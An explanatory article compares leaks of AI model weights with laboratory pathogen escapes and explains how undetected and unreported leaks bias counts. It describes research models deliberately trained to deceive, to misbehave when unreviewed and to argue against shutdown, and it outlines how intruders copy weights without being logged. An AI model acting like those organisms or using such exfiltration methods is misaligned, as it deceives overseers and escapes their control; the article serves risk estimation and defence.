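# Why copied AI model weights leave fewer traces than escaped pathogens, and how leak estimates can be corrected

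## What counts as a leak, and what does a count of leaks measure?

An AI model leak happens when a copy of a model's weights reaches someone who isn't authorised to hold it. The weights are the learned numbers that make the model work, and they are stored in ordinary computer files. Nobody knows how often such leaks happen. Copying a file damages nothing and the new holder can run the model in private, so the known cases may be a small part of the total. Escapes of pathogens from laboratories are also hard to count, but an escaped pathogen may make people ill, and doctors can sometimes trace an illness to its source. The comparison matters in practice because one branch of AI safety research deliberately trains models to misbehave, and both supporters and critics of that research discuss it in terms of laboratory accidents.

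### Weights and checkpoints

Training a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, means adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, step by step until the model produces useful text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert survey of the risks of general-purpose AI, describes weights as the mathematical parameters that let a model process inputs and generate outputs. Developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, during training. One training run can leave many checkpoints, any of which could leak.

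The weights file holds nearly everything the developer paid for. The research organisation RAND (2024) cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who takes the weights avoids those costs and needs only the architecture (the plan of how the numbers fit together) and the computing power to run the model. RAND put the cost of that computing power at less than half a US cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). An engineer can remember the architecture, and an outsider might infer it from the structure of the weights. The holder can then use the model without the developer's restrictions or monitoring.

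### Models trained to misbehave

A misaligned model is one that pursues goals its developers did not intend. To test a method for catching deceptive models, researchers need a model they already know is deceptive, so some build one. *Model Organisms of Misalignment*, a 2023 proposal from researchers at the AI company Anthropic, argued for doing this systematically. Its name comes from biology. In the talk *Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic*, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic compares the work to mouse studies, in which scientists create a disease in the laboratory to understand it.

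One experiment in the proposal illustrates such a model. The researchers begin every training conversation with an instruction to tell the user that the AI hates them, but reward only replies that look helpful, harmless and honest. They give the model a label marking each conversation as training or real use, and a scratchpad for reasoning that is hidden from the scoring system. After training, they switch the label to real use and check whether the hostile goal returns.

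More recent examples are subtler. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, trained five small models that misbehave only when their standing instructions suggest that nobody reviews the answers. One then fails to mention obvious dangers, and another argues against its own shutdown. The team tried ten kinds of prompting attack on these models and on five benign controls, but the results did not distinguish the two groups. A stranger who found one of these models might chat with it for a long time and notice nothing odd. The team also ran its method on seven models built by another group, so weights of this kind do pass between research teams in the normal course of work.

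### The comparison with gain-of-function research

Gain-of-function research gives a pathogen new or stronger traits, such as the ability to infect another species. *Is AI Gain-of-Function research a thing?*, an online forum post, borrows the example of a mutation that would let influenza B, which infects only humans and harbour seals, infect rabbits. The post asks whether AI safety work that builds dangerous abilities in order to test defences needs similar precautions. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) uses "gain-of-function" for training an AI system to be harmful to learn its limits, and holds that such work may be prudent only with strict safety procedures and oversight. It also warns that a leak or hack could quickly put a dangerous system beyond its developers' control, because copying one is as easy as copy and paste.

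Defenders of the research reply that many of these models pose no leak risk. A weak model that learns to overpower a weak simulated overseer can show researchers how that failure starts, and anyone who stole it would have only a weak model. Researchers can also train a harmless stand-in for the behaviour they fear, such as planting bugs that delete one particular file, to check whether code review catches sabotage. Defenders also argue that misaligned AI, unlike a novel pathogen, may well appear even if nobody deliberately makes it. A novel pathogen probably never would. If misaligned AI does appear, it is better to have practised dealing with it.

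For small models the reply is persuasive. Kane and colleagues started from Qwen3-8B, an open model that anyone can download, and a thief gains very little from a version of it that has learned to be lazy. But the reply concerns how much harm a leak would do, not how often leaks happen, and a harmless file can leak as easily as a dangerous one. The reply also becomes less persuasive as the underlying model gets stronger. *Model Organisms of Misalignment* defended its approach partly by arguing that the best models of 2023 still failed tests of self-replication. It also limited the danger to a few scenarios, such as a model breaking out of its datacentre, "so long as" nobody released the models publicly. That condition no longer holds if a model leaks. The argument from limited capabilities is also weaker now. According to The Next Web, Anthropic withheld a model called Claude Mythos Preview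 from general release in April 2026 because of its abilities in offensive hacking.

Someone therefore has to estimate how often the stronger models leak, but AI has almost no track record to draw on. RAND knew of one case, "and arguably two", in which one of the most capable models of its time had irreversibly leaked. The comparison with pathogens then becomes a source of numbers as well as warnings, because biology has decades of accident reports and published rates per laboratory or per worker. Once people think of a research model as a kind of pathogen, it is natural to use the pathogen's accident rate, and the vocabulary encourages this. *On AI, let’s not replicate the gain-of-function failures*, an August 2026 opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, already uses the phrase "lab leaks" for AI.

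*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* uses biology more modestly, as a source of precedent. It cites the accidental release of anthrax from a Soviet military facility at Sverdlovsk in 1979, which killed at least 66 people after a procedural failure and poor maintenance, as evidence that well-funded organisations have serious accidents even without commercial pressure. One true case is enough to support that claim. Applying a leak rate from biology to AI would be justified only if both kinds of laboratory lost control of their material about equally often and the records of those losses were about equally complete.

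### What counts as a leak

A leak is any copying of a model's weights without permission. This includes theft by hackers, an employee taking the files home, and a colleague sending them to the wrong person. It counts as a leak regardless of motive and whether or not anyone later runs the model. A leak is public if someone posts the weights where anyone can find them, and covert if the holder keeps the copy and its use private. A leak is still covert if a small closed group passes the file around, but it becomes public once a member posts the file.

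News reports and official statements often put three other events under the same word.

Authorised publication is, in principle, the easiest case to exclude from a count of leaks, because the developer chose to release the weights and no security failed. Many developers let anyone download their weights, and the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) calls such models open-weight. The physical outcome is the same as that of a public leak, and the developer cannot reverse it. Hosting sites can take files down, but, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes, people who already hold copies can keep them and post them again. Authorised releases still affect how much a leak matters, because dangerous models can be public without a leak. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reported that in July 2026 the model-sharing site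 Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models with tags indicating that someone had removed their safeguards.

Unauthorised use of a model is harder to distinguish from a leak of its weights, because it does involve a breach. Most people use the strongest models through an interface. They send requests to the provider's computers, which run the model and return only the answers. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026), a handful of people in a private online forum got access to Claude Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced a limited release, and went on using it regularly. Fortune (2026) wrote that the model "was leaked". These people had access to the model, not a copy of its weights, and they got it partly through someone working for a contractor. Anthropic said it had no evidence that the access had spread beyond that contractor's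 systems. A provider that discovers such access can cut it off, but it can't stop people from running weights they have already copied.

The third event is imitation. A company can put millions of questions to a rival's model, collect the answers and train its own model on them, a technique called distillation. In April 2026 the White House accused mainly China-based groups of doing this on an industrial scale through proxy accounts. Axios' headline, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), makes it sound as if files were taken. MeriTalk reported that in September three US security agencies named six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, and said they had drawn billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. This may be a serious loss to the companies whose models are imitated, but their weights are not copied. The imitator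 trains new weights that reproduce some of the original's abilities. Outsiders also cannot distil a model they cannot query, so imitation is a small worry for a research model kept on the laboratory's internal systems.

RAND's study uses a broader scope, the "theft, copying, or mimicry" of weights, which is sensible for a security team that wants to protect an investment. But the count depends on the scope. Including the Mythos episode and each of the six companies would add seven entries, none of which would help measure how often files get out.

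### From event to count

Even a list with a strict definition of a leak includes only leaks that have passed through several steps. After a leak happens, someone other than the thief has to notice it and be able to report it. That person or their employer then has to decide to tell others. Finally, whoever keeps the list has to hear of the case and judge that it belongs there.

The detection probability is the chance that someone able to report a leak notices it. The reporting probability is the chance that a noticed leak enters the record, which requires both someone deciding to report the leak and someone deciding to list it. The product of the two is the recorded share, written *p*, the fraction of real leaks that the count includes.

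Suppose ten leaks happen. Developers notice four of them, so the detection probability is 40%. Two of those four reach the list, so the reporting probability is 50%. This probability is calculated from only the four noticed leaks because a company cannot report a leak it never noticed. The recorded share is 0.4 × 0.5, or 20% of all leaks.

The same 20% would result if developers noticed only two leaks and reported both. Disclosure rules help in the first case, where developers kept two known leaks secret, but in the second only better detection would add to the list. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions recent incident-reporting provisions in the European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI and in a Californian law, SB 53, but judges it too early to assess their effects.

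An average detection rate can also hide large differences between types of leak. Suppose two of the ten leaks are public and eight are covert, and the four that developers notice are the two public leaks and two of the covert ones. Developers then detect 100% of public leaks and 25% of covert ones. If the companies report the public leaks, which they can hardly deny, and stay silent about the others, the list of reported leaks contains two public leaks and no covert ones. Someone who treated that list as complete would conclude that people who obtain weights always post them.

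A count of leaks also depends on which leaks its compiler includes. RAND's one or two cases are known, irreversible leaks of models that were among the most capable of their time. That count suits RAND's purpose, which is the security of frontier models, but it excludes small research models like those of Kane and colleagues, which could leak every month without changing it.

An accident rate borrowed from another field depends on the share of accidents that field records. As an invented example, suppose AI developers and biology laboratories each have ten escapes in the same period, but 20% of the developers' escapes are recorded and 60% of the laboratories' are. The records would show two escapes for the developers and six for the laboratories, so the laboratories would appear to have three times as many even though the true numbers are equal. Pathogen records also have gaps, and how much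 of the apparent difference is real depends on how large those gaps are.

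## How are escaped pathogens noticed, and how many are missed?

When a laboratory worker catches the pathogen they work with, the infection can be noticed in several ways. The worker may fall ill and see a doctor, who may order a test that identifies the microbe. Relatives or colleagues may soon fall ill and see doctors too. Even people who never feel ill usually produce antibodies, proteins that the immune system makes against a particular microbe, and a blood test can find these long after the infection has gone. Scientists can also compare the microbe's genome with those of strains stored in laboratories. If the microbe closely matches a strain that no longer circulates in nature, it probably came from a laboratory.

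Any of these steps can fail. Some infections cause no symptoms, and a doctor may treat a fever without testing for its cause. Even after a correct diagnosis, people may not realise that the illness began with an escape, because influenza and brucellosis are also caught outside laboratories.

### Why large outbreaks are easier to notice

Let s be the chance that any one infection leads someone to recognise a laboratory escape. The chance that it doesn't is 1 − s. If the outbreak infects N people, the chance that all N infections go unrecognised is (1 − s)^N, so the chance that someone notices the outbreak is

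1 − (1 − s)^N

Suppose s is 0.05, a figure chosen only for illustration. The chance of noticing the escape is then 5% if it infects one person, 40% if it infects ten and over 99% if it infects a hundred.

The formula assumes that doctors notice or miss each infection independently, but in real outbreaks they may miss many cases for the same reason. Suppose that s is zero for half of all escapes, because local doctors have no means of recognising the pathogen, and 0.10 for the other half. The average is still 0.05, but the chance of noticing an outbreak of a hundred people falls to about 50%. Governments can also hide every case at once. After the 1979 anthrax release at Sverdlovsk, Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the KGB reportedly destroyed most of the hospital records (Dhawan, Pan-ngum and colleagues, 2026, *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*).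 The Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the accident thirteen years later. Dependence can also help detection, because once doctors recognise one case they usually test that patient's contacts.

The size of an outbreak depends on R, the average number of people each infected person infects. One escaped infection leads to an average of R further infections, those lead to R², and so on. If R is below 1, the expected total, 1 + R + R² + …, is 1/(1 − R). With R = 0.5, that is two people, including the first, and with s = 0.05 an escape of that size would go unnoticed about nine times in ten. If R is above 1, the outbreak can keep growing until people intervene or it runs out of people to infect, and somebody will almost certainly notice it eventually.

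The chance of detecting an escape therefore rises with the harm it does. A record that depends on people falling ill will include most of the disasters but few of the small escapes, whereas copying a file of model weights does not make anyone ill.

Most escapes seem to be small. *Laboratory-acquired infections in Canada from 2016 to 2021* (El Jaouhari, Striha and colleagues, 2022) described nine infected workers, none of whom infected anyone else. American laboratories sent the Centers for Disease Control 639 reports of possible releases between 2004 and 2010. Eleven involved infections, none of which spread to other people, according to *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses*.

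In early 2004, four people at China's National Institute of Virology in Beijing caught the SARS virus in separate incidents. Two graduate students fell ill in February and infected nobody. In March, a third student, who did not work with the virus, went into hospital with pneumonia. She infected her mother, who died, and a nurse, who infected five more people. Reports of the nurse's illness in April led to an investigation, which also found an infected postdoctoral researcher. According to the official account, antibody tests revealed the February infections only in May. Dhawan and colleagues point out that both students had been in hospital in February, and suspect that the institute already knew. If they are right, the problem in February was reporting more than detection. Either way, the world learned of the two February infections because a later one had spread.

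### A polio infection found in sewage

A case from the Netherlands shows that an escape can lack all the usual signs. A few Dutch facilities keep live poliovirus to make vaccines or diagnose the disease. Since 2020 the national authority has had their wastewater tested routinely. The laboratory tries to grow virus from each sample, so a positive result means that live virus has got out. *Wild poliovirus type 3 (WPV3)-shedding event following detection in environmental surveillance* (Duizer, Ruijs and colleagues, 2023) reported that 73 of the 74 samples from 2022 were negative. The positive sample came from a site in Bilthoven on 15 November.

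By 21 November the laboratory had isolated a wild type 3 poliovirus. Its genome matched the seed stock used for vaccine production, apart from two mutations in one isolate and three in the other. The match pointed to the facility as the source, and the mutations suggested that the virus had been multiplying inside a person, because virus that leaked straight from a production tank would have had little chance to mutate.

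The investigators asked all 51 employees with access to the strain, all of them vaccinated, for stool and blood samples. One employee had antibodies from a recent infection and was shedding the virus without symptoms. That employee's virus shared a mutation with the virus found in the sewage, so the employee was the most likely source. Because fewer than 90% of people in the employee's area were vaccinated, the employee isolated in a house provided by the company from 8 December. The shedding stopped on 5 January 2023, and the isolation ended six days later. The team also tested 54 stool samples from 16 colleagues and 11 private contacts and found no virus.

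Without the sewage sampling, the infection would probably have gone unnoticed. The employee had no reason to see a doctor and no contact fell ill, so nobody would have had a reason to look for the evidence in the employee's blood and in the viral genome. Duizer and colleagues conclude that without routine monitoring, a breach of this kind can go unnoticed and unreported even when it infects someone. In the formula, N was 1, and s would have been close to zero with ordinary medical care alone.

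Sewage sampling can also miss an infection. The laboratory tested samples every three weeks in 2022. The next sample from the same site, on 6 December, contained no live virus, even though stool samples from 5 and 8 December showed that the employee was still shedding it. If the November sample had also contained no live virus, the infection might have ended without anyone noticing.

An infection is much easier to detect when somebody sees the accident. In April 2017 a tube came loose in a Dutch vaccine plant and sprayed concentrated type 2 poliovirus into the room. *Response to a wild poliovirus type 2 (WPV2)-shedding event following accidental exposure* (Duizer, Ruijs and colleagues, 2017) describes how health officials monitored the two exposed workers from the start and found virus in one worker's stool four days later. That worker infected nobody else either. The harm was about the same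 as in the previous case, but in 2017 the first clue was the spill itself.

Even polio, which is watched this closely because the world is trying to eradicate it, has gaps in its record. *Facility-Associated Release of Polioviruses into Communities* (Bandyopadhyay, Singh and colleagues, 2019) reviews more than eighty years of releases. In India, doctors found a laboratory reference strain in ten children with sudden paralysis between 2000 and 2003, after the natural type 2 virus had disappeared. The source was probably a laboratory, but nobody ever identified which one. The review found no documented laboratory accidents between 1955 and 1991. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues find this hard to explain, and suggest that weaker surveillance and looser reporting rules contributed. They say that the known incidents may be only a small share of the total.

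### Large outbreaks that took time to explain

When many people fall ill, doctors notice the disease, but they may take much longer to connect it with a laboratory. The H1N1 influenza of 1977 is the extreme case. This type of influenza had disappeared from humans in 1957. It reappeared in north-eastern China in May 1977, reached the Soviet Union and then spread around the world. Most of those who fell ill were under about 20, too young to have met the virus before it vanished. (Dhawan and colleagues date the Soviet report to the World Health Organization to September 1977. *The Growing Phenomenon of ‘Frozen’ Virus Genome Sequences* gives December.)

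The main evidence that the 1977 H1N1 influenza virus came from a laboratory was that its genes were almost identical to those of strains isolated around 1950. Influenza viruses accumulate mutations as they pass from person to person, so a virus that had circulated unseen for 27 years should have been genetically quite different. According to *The re-emergence of H1N1 influenza virus in 1977* (2010), the missing decades of evolution suggested that someone had accidentally released the strain from a freezer.

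Dhawan and colleagues write that the idea of an accident became widely accepted only in 2009 and 2010, more than thirty years after the outbreak, which infected millions. Chinese and Soviet virologists had rejected it, and Western scientists had avoided the subject to protect Cold War cooperation. Researchers still do not know which institution the virus came from, or whether it escaped from a laboratory or a live-vaccine trial.

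The case also shows a limit of the formula. Every patient carried nearly the same virus, so once scientists had sequenced a few samples, a million more infections added little evidence about where it came from. The genetic evidence was useful because the strain had been extinct for twenty years. An escaped strain that resembled the influenza already in circulation would have gone unnoticed among the ordinary cases.

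An unchanged genome does not always prove that a virus escaped from a laboratory, either. In 1995 an epidemic of Venezuelan equine encephalitis, a mosquito-borne disease of horses and people, infected about 100,000 people in Venezuela and Colombia. The virus matched a 1963 strain that a nearby laboratory used in diagnostic reagents, and many investigators concluded that it had escaped. Between 2000 and 2003, outbreaks of almost the same virus occurred far from any such laboratory, and the virus had again barely changed. The original investigators then reconsidered, although nobody has found a natural mechanism that would keep the virus so stable.

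The leak in Lanzhou, in north-western China, was easier to trace, but the first cases were found only months after people had breathed in the bacteria. In late July and August 2019, a plant making brucellosis vaccine for animals used expired disinfectant, and its waste gas carried live *Brucella* bacteria downwind. The first known cases of brucellosis, which rarely kills people, appeared in November at a veterinary research institute in the path of the gas, and by December 181 people there had tested positive. The bacteria belonged to a vaccine strain, and the city had seen little brucellosis before, so the plant came under suspicion. A year later, the city's health commission had tested 68,571 people and counted 10,528 cases.

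Many of those infected may not have felt ill. Dhawan and colleagues mention a study of 96 people exposed early on who had antibodies but no symptoms. But with so many infections, someone would very likely have noticed even if s were tiny. If each infection had a 1 in 2,000 chance of leading to the discovery, the formula gives a chance above 99% that at least one of the 10,528 infections would have led to it. At the same rate, a leak that infected twenty people downwind would have had a 1% chance of being discovered.

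### How much the lists of incidents leave out

Pathogen records are incomplete, so they can't provide a full count against which to measure AI leaks. *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* (Manheim and Lewis, 2022) lists 71 events involving pathogens that someone could use as a weapon or that need similar safeguards. The list draws on journals, government reports, books and newspapers, and includes deliberate attacks as well as accidents. An earlier review of papers in PubMed, the main database of medical research, had found only three of the 71.

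That comparison exaggerates the gap somewhat. The PubMed review covered only infections in American workplaces from 2006 to 2015, and only 23 of the 71 events in Manheim and Lewis's table happened in the United States in those years. Some of the 23 infected only animals, or nobody. Three out of 23 is still poor, which suggests that the medical literature alone is a bad guide to how often accidents happen.

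Manheim and Lewis call their own list a lower bound, largely because people have incentives not to report accidents. Workers who report an accident may be blamed for it, their laboratory may lose funding, and the government that paid for the work may be embarrassed. Newspapers cover an accident if somebody dies or there is a scandal. The public learned of three tularaemia infections at Boston University because the university reported them late, and Manheim and Lewis doubt that anyone outside the regulatory system would have noticed otherwise.

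Many of the other cases came from the Sunshine Project, a campaign group that asked many American universities for their records. Only a fraction of its requests succeeded, and they covered only the years up to 2006. The official reports to Congress for the same period omit many of the events the group found. Statisticians can use the partial overlap between such lists to help estimate how many events are missing from all of them.

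Some laboratory infections cause no symptoms, so they would not reach the lists through a doctor. Routine blood tests have found antibodies in laboratory workers who did not know they had been infected, and often nobody could identify the accident responsible. Manheim and Lewis note that these cases make up a growing share of the infections in official American reports.

The best evidence on the size of the gap is an anonymous survey of Belgian laboratories, cited by Manheim and Lewis, that covered 2007 to 2012. The public record contained three laboratory infections. Respondents described 74 to 95 more, including 19 to 26 that involved dangerous pathogens such as those that cause tuberculosis and rabies. Taken at face value, these numbers mean that the public record held 3% to 4% of the infections that laboratory staff knew about. This figure is rough, since people may misremember and two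 colleagues may describe the same case. It also estimates only the reporting probability, because respondents could not mention infections they had never noticed. The recorded share, which also accounts for unnoticed infections, would be lower.

A larger list has similar gaps. Blacksell, Dhawan and colleagues (2023), in *Laboratory-acquired infections and pathogen escapes worldwide between 2000 and 2021*, found 309 infected people in 94 reports, and counted 16 escapes separately. A more recent review, *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories* (Garbuglia, Zulian and colleagues, 2026), wrongly describes the 309 people as 309 incidents. One outbreak of *Salmonella* among students and laboratory employees across 38 American states accounts for 109 of the 309, so dividing 309 by a number of laboratories to get an accident rate would count that outbreak 109 times.

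The United States accounts for 238 of the 309 infected people, or 77%. American laboratories do a great deal of this research, but they are unlikely to have three quarters of the world's infections. A larger share of American cases is probably published. Blacksell and colleagues searched only in English, Chinese and German, and they say that relying on public information biases their results. They also excluded infections found by routine blood testing of staff, so the list omits many silent cases.

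### What mandatory reporting adds

Few countries require laboratories to report accidents, according to Chatham House's *Laboratory accidents and biocontainment breaches*. Canada has done so since the end of 2015. Facilities licensed to handle pathogens of moderate or higher risk must tell the Public Health Agency about each accident that could have infected someone, even if no one was infected. *Surveillance of laboratory exposures to human pathogens and toxins, Canada, 2024* (Tran, Gauthier and colleagues, 2025) reports 71 confirmed exposure incidents in 2024 (67.5 per 1,000 licences), which affected 132 people. Only one incident led to a confirmed infection, and two more led to suspected infections.

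Where reporting is compulsory, a much smaller share of recorded accidents lead to infections than in the lists researchers compile from publications. Dhawan and colleagues found 70 reported leaks since 1901, and 80% of them had infected people in the community. In Canada, by contrast, fewer than 3% of the 322 exposure incidents reported from 2016 to 2021 infected even the worker. Part of the difference comes from definitions, since Dhawan and colleagues were looking for escapes and the Canadian system also covers accidents in which the pathogen never left the room. But we would also expect such a difference if most harmless accidents stay out of the public record unless the law requires a report.

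Reports also arrive quickly. The median delay between an incident and its report was five days in 2024. In 2022 it was 5.5 days, and laboratories sent 25 of that year's 40 confirmed reports within a week, according to Abalos, Gauthier and colleagues (2023), in *Surveillance of laboratory exposures to human pathogens and toxins, Canada, 2022*. These delays cover only the accidents that laboratories noticed and reported.

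The rate is hard to interpret. It rose from 38 incidents per 1,000 licences in 2022 to 67.5 in 2024. Tran and colleagues think that a return to normal work after the COVID-19 pandemic may explain part of the increase, but that laboratories may also have become more familiar with the reporting process. These figures alone can't show whether laboratories became less careful or reported more of their incidents.

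The nine Canadian infections from 2016 to 2021 show where the system might still miss cases. In four of them, the worker or a colleague recognised the accident when it happened. Three of those workers fell ill, and the fourth had antibodies but no symptoms. In the other five cases, nobody noticed the accident at the time, and investigators traced it only after the worker became ill. A worker who was infected in an unnoticed accident and never felt ill would appear in the record only if a blood test happened to find the antibodies.

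Later figures also suggest that unnoticed accidents matter. *Affected Persons in Laboratory Exposures to Human Pathogens and Toxins in Canada* (Tran, Abalos and colleagues, 2026) covers 1,058 people involved in incidents from 2016 to 2024, of whom 36 had confirmed or suspected infections. The route of exposure was unknown for 11 of the 36 (31%), compared with 10% of those who were not infected. People who notice an accident can wash a wound or take preventive drugs, so it makes sense that unknown routes are more common among the infected. Canada probably has one of the most complete records of laboratory accidents in the world, but the officials who run it still say they cannot estimate how many go unreported.

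## Why can weights be copied and used without anyone noticing?

Unlike an escaped pathogen, copied weights make nobody ill, and copying them can look just like ordinary computer work. Most of the evidence is in the developer's own records and may be gone before anyone looks for it.

### The original stays in place

A computer copies a file by reading it and writing the same numbers somewhere else. The original doesn't change, so a developer who checks the stored weights will find them intact. In SecurityWeek's *AI Weights*, Sella Nevo and Dan Lahav, who co-wrote the 2024 RAND report, describe how an advanced attacker can break in and copy the weights without altering the file, and may then misuse them without anyone knowing.

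Checking the stock is a weak test for pathogens too, because a worker can breathe in a few bacteria without any vial going missing, and someone who steals a drop of a culture can grow more. But a biology laboratory at least has a list of its vials, while AI developers may not know how many legitimate copies of a model they have. RAND notes that researchers may copy weights to another server to work on them and leave untracked copies inside the company's network. Checkpoints add many more files. A team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, which publishes nearly everything it produces, released 380 checkpoints for the six models in *K2-Horizon* (2026), including 70 for a single small model. A developer with that many files can easily forget one on a poorly protected server.

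### The copy does nothing by itself

A virus may spread without anyone intending it, but a file of model weights spreads only if somebody copies it or runs a capable model with the tools and access to copy itself. The person holding the file also doesn't fall ill, so they don't need to contact anyone the way a patient needs to see a doctor.

The developer doesn't receive the requests that the holder of a stolen model sends to it. Whether anyone else could notice depends on the hardware the model needs. The K2 team designed its model of about 7 billion weights for consumer hardware, so a person could run a stolen model of that size at home. The team's largest model, with about 375 billion weights, needs a server with several specialised chips. Many thieves would have to rent one, and the rental company might notice something odd, but a government or a large company could use its own server.

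Misuse may not reveal the theft either. Someone who receives a convincing fraudulent email sees only the email, and even an investigator who suspects that AI wrote it would have many public models to consider. A stolen model could therefore do a lot of harm without anyone tracing it to a leak.

Finally, copied weights work as well after ten years as on the first day, as long as the disk survives, and the holder can move them to a new disk at any time. Frozen pathogens can also last for decades, as the 1977 influenza strain probably did, but somebody has to maintain the freezer, and others may find the vials. Old weights lose value as newer models overtake them. But if somebody stole a model in 2026 and first used it openly in 2036, every list of leaks compiled in between would have left it out.

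### Why a hundred copies are hardly easier to notice than one

The outbreak formula, 1 − (1 − s)^N, can be applied to covert copies. N is then the number of copies, and s is the chance that any one of them leads someone to recognise the leak. Suppose s is 0.0001, again a figure chosen only for illustration. With 100 copies, the chance of noticing the leak is

1 − 0.9999^100 ≈ 0.01

or about 1%. With the value of 0.05 used earlier for infections, the chance for 100 people was over 99%. At s = 0.0001, it would take about 6,900 copies to give an even chance of discovery.

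Even 1% is probably too high if one person controls all the copies, because the copies' chances of revealing the leak are then not independent. The owner takes the same precautions with all hundred copies, whereas a hundred infected people have different bodies, relatives and doctors. If the owner's behaviour alone determines whether anyone finds out, the chance of discovery is 0.01%, the same as for a single copy.

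The chance of detection therefore depends more on how many people hold the file than on how many copies exist. Each new holder might boast about it, try to sell it or fall out with the others. If one of them posts the weights publicly, thousands of strangers can examine them and the developer is likely to hear about it. Publicity is the main thing that raises the chance of detection, and a holder who wants to keep the leak secret can avoid publicity.

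### Who tells the victim

Most people who steal weights to use them benefit from keeping the theft secret, because they avoid prosecution and keep any access they still have to the developer's network. They also need little help from others. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to RAND's 2024 report, compares stolen weights with stolen training methods. A method is useful only to someone with the computing power, data and engineers to apply it, whereas someone with the weights can run the model or train it further straight away.

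Extortionists are the exception, because they can't demand money without telling the victim. Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, investigates break-ins to computer systems. Its *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) covers its investigations in 2025. Attackers themselves told the victim in 14% of all cases and in 44% of ransomware cases, where they typically lock up an organisation's data and demand payment.

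| Who first alerted the victim | All cases | Ransomware cases |
|---|---:|---:|
| The victim's own staff or systems | 52% | 41% |
| An outside organisation | 34% | 15% |
| The attackers | 14% | 44% |

These figures cover all break-ins, not just thefts of weights, but the reason attackers reveal themselves should be the same. Someone who steals weights for a ransom will contact the developer, while a spy or a competitor who wants to use the model has no reason to. A record of known thefts would therefore overrepresent extortion and underrepresent espionage.

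### How long intruders go unnoticed

Dwell time is the time between an intruder's entry into a computer system and the discovery of the break-in. The median in Mandiant's 2025 cases was 14 days, up from 11 the year before. It was 122 days both for espionage and for cases involving North Korean IT workers, who typically get remote jobs at foreign companies under false identities. In cases involving BRICKSTORM, a program that gives intruders a hidden way back into a network, the average was 393 days.

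All these figures come from break-ins that somebody discovered. Suppose victims discover 60 of 100 break-ins, and the median dwell time of those 60 is 14 days. The published median would be 14 days, and it would be the same if 4,000 break-ins had gone undiscovered instead of 40. The 52% figure has the same limitation. It is the share of known break-ins in which victims found the first evidence themselves, so it doesn't show the detection probability, which is the share of all break-ins that anyone noticed.

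The sample also leaves out any 2025 break-in that won't be discovered until 2028, which makes changes in the median dwell time hard to interpret. If investigators became better at finding old, well-hidden intrusions, the median could go up. Mandiant attributes most of the recent rise to long-running espionage and North Korean IT worker cases, which could reflect either more such intrusions or better detection of them.

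Even attacks that are noticed may go unreported. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the state attacks they knew about, at least those by well-resourced attackers, had never become public. RAND concludes that estimates based only on detected operations would be systematically too low. The experts' remark concerns the probability that a noticed attack is reported, so attacks that nobody noticed would be additional.

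### The traces that copying leaves

Copying weights leaves evidence, at least for a while. The storage system may record which account opened the file and when. Network equipment may record a large transfer to an unfamiliar address. If the thief first gathers the files on another machine inside the network, new files appear on that machine and its free space shrinks. RAND includes an access log in the lowest of its five security levels. At the next level, RAND asks developers to record every sensitive interaction with the weights in a log whose past entries nobody can edit.

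But an access record is useful only if the access looks unusual. Researchers read entire weights files for their work, and RAND notes that popular software for debugging models and studying their internals gives users full access to the weights. An employee who copies the file to steal it may leave the same log entry as a colleague running an experiment. An outsider with an employee's password can look just as ordinary. According to Mandiant, intruders who stay hidden for more than a year often rely on legitimate accounts instead of specially written malware.

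Some attackers avoid being logged. Many organisations run several virtual computers on one physical machine, and Mandiant describes intruders who copy a virtual computer's whole disk from the storage layer underneath it. They never log in to the virtual computer, so its own security software records nothing. Others hide on routers and similar network devices. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) explains that these devices have little storage and can't run the usual security tools, so investigators often have few traces to examine. Intruders also delete logs and disguise their changes to files.

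Logs expire even if nobody tampers with them. Organisations commonly keep them for 90 days, so if a company discovers an intruder after 393 days, its logs no longer cover the first 303. If the intruder was equally likely to copy the weights on any day of the break-in, the chance that the logs still cover the day of the copying is 90/393, or 23%. For a break-in lasting 122 days, it is 74%. The chance is lower in both cases if intruders tend to copy the weights soon after getting in.

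Missing logs can also produce false reports. Mandiant warns that an organisation unable to establish what an intruder took may have to assume the worst and disclose it, so a developer might report a theft of weights that never happened. This can happen only after somebody has discovered the break-in, so leaks that nobody suspects still go unreported.

### Are models too large to steal unnoticed?

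Size is a good reason to expect weights to be easier to guard than pathogens. A quantity of virus too small to see can start an infection, but the strongest AI models take up terabytes (thousands of gigabytes). In a 2024 report, RAND assumes that this size, which it expects to grow, makes unauthorised copying easier to monitor or prevent. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) describes the thief's trade-off between speed and secrecy. A large, fast transfer is easier to detect and interrupt, while a very slow one may take so long that the weights are no longer worth stealing.

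Developers can make weights harder to copy by limiting how much data can leave the computers that hold them. One of RAND's examples is a limit of 1 gigabyte a month for each approved researcher. At that rate, one researcher would need more than 80 years to take out a terabyte.

How easily weights can be copied unnoticed depends on file size. Willison (2026) reported that Kimi K3, an open model released in July 2026 with 2.8 trillion weights, takes up 1.56 terabytes. Most research models are much smaller. The files in *K2-Horizon* use about two bytes per weight, so a model with 8 billion weights, like the one Kane and colleagues modified, takes up about 16 GB.

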